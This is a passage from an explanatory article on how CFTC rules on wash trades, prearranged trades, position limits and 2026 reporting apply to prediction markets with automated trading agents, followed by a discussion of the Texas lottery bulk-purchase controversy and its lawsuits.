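American rules focus on how people trade. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator, requires the exchanges it registers to ban wash trades and most prearranged trades. In a wash trade, someone in effect trades with themselves, which creates the appearance of activity without any real risk. In a prearranged trade, two parties privately agree on the terms before sending their orders to the exchange. These requirements apply to Kalshi and to the American exchange that Polymarket acquired in 2025.

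An owner with several agents could break the first rule by accident. If one agent bids 40 cents for a YES contract and another bids 60 cents for NO in the same market, the exchange can match the two orders because together they cover the $1 payout. The owner has paid $1 for a pair that will pay $1, and the market has recorded a trade with no real change in ownership or risk. If the owner planned this, regulators could treat it as a wash trade. The owner could avoid the problem by sending every order through one program that cancels such matches.

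Agents with different owners risk breaking the second rule if they agree on a trade by private message and then use the exchange only to carry it out. Agreeing to share the profit from contracts bought on the open market doesn't carry the same risk, although other laws may restrict agreements not to compete.

Registered exchanges must also set either position limits or thresholds that trigger closer monitoring, where needed to prevent manipulation. The CFTC sets its own limits for some contracts on farm products, metals and energy. For those limits, federal law counts people who trade under an agreement as one person. This addresses the weakness of ordinary identity checks, but regulators still have to discover the agreement. A position limit would rarely affect someone buying complete sets, because the cheap offers usually run out first. In the earlier four-candidate market, they ran out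 after 300 sets.

Kalshi and Polymarket both let customers' programs place orders, and the owner remains responsible for what a program does. Racetracks limit how fast teams that bet by computer can place bets just before a race.

The CFTC's main proposal of 2026, issued in June, wouldn't change the treatment of complete sets. It concerns the types of event contracts that exchanges can list, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026).

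A rule that the CFTC completed in November should make it easier for regulators to see when several accounts have the same owner. From January 29, 2027, exchanges must report event contracts under the system used for futures and collect data on traders' identities, according to Tupikova (2026) in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*. The data won't necessarily reveal an agreement between people who have no formal connection.

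### Is it unfair to buy every ticket?

Critics of the Texas purchase say the group rigged the lottery. Attorney General Ken Paxton said people were trying to "rig the system to win on demand" (The Texas Tribune, *Investigations into the Texas Lottery grow after courier controversy*, 2025). Governor Greg Abbott called for a lottery that is "fair and transparent for everyone" (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Texas Rangers To Investigate Two Texas Lottery Incidents*, 2025).

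Some players have sued. The Baptist Standard reports that Dawn Nettles, who monitors the lottery, filed a class action for fraud against the lottery's former director and against Lottery.com and IGT, the company that ran the lottery's systems. Less than a month after the bulk purchase, another player won $7.5 million. He sued because he believed his jackpot would have been much larger without the purchase.

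His complaint points to the people most likely to have lost out, the players in later drawings. Rook TX held the only winning ticket, so nobody else in that drawing would have won the jackpot. Without the group's tickets, the money would have carried over to later drawings, though someone else might have won the larger jackpot before he did.

The opposing view is that the group paid the posted price for tickets anyone could buy and accepted the risk of having to share the prize. Sam Bassett, who represents the former director, said that his client's leadership had raised millions for schools and veterans and that "there was no crime", KERA News reported.

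This defence justifies buying every ticket better than it justifies how the group did it. Everyone paid the same price, but ordinary customers couldn't get extra terminals or use unauthorised QR codes to enter millions of combinations. A lottery could answer that complaint by offering every customer the same bulk service. That wouldn't answer the objection from Bates, the former Irish lottery director, that a syndicate shouldn't take a jackpot that regular players had built up.

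Both complaints are weaker against someone who buys a complete set in a prediction market. The buyer takes no carryover from earlier players, and the sellers chose the prices they would accept.
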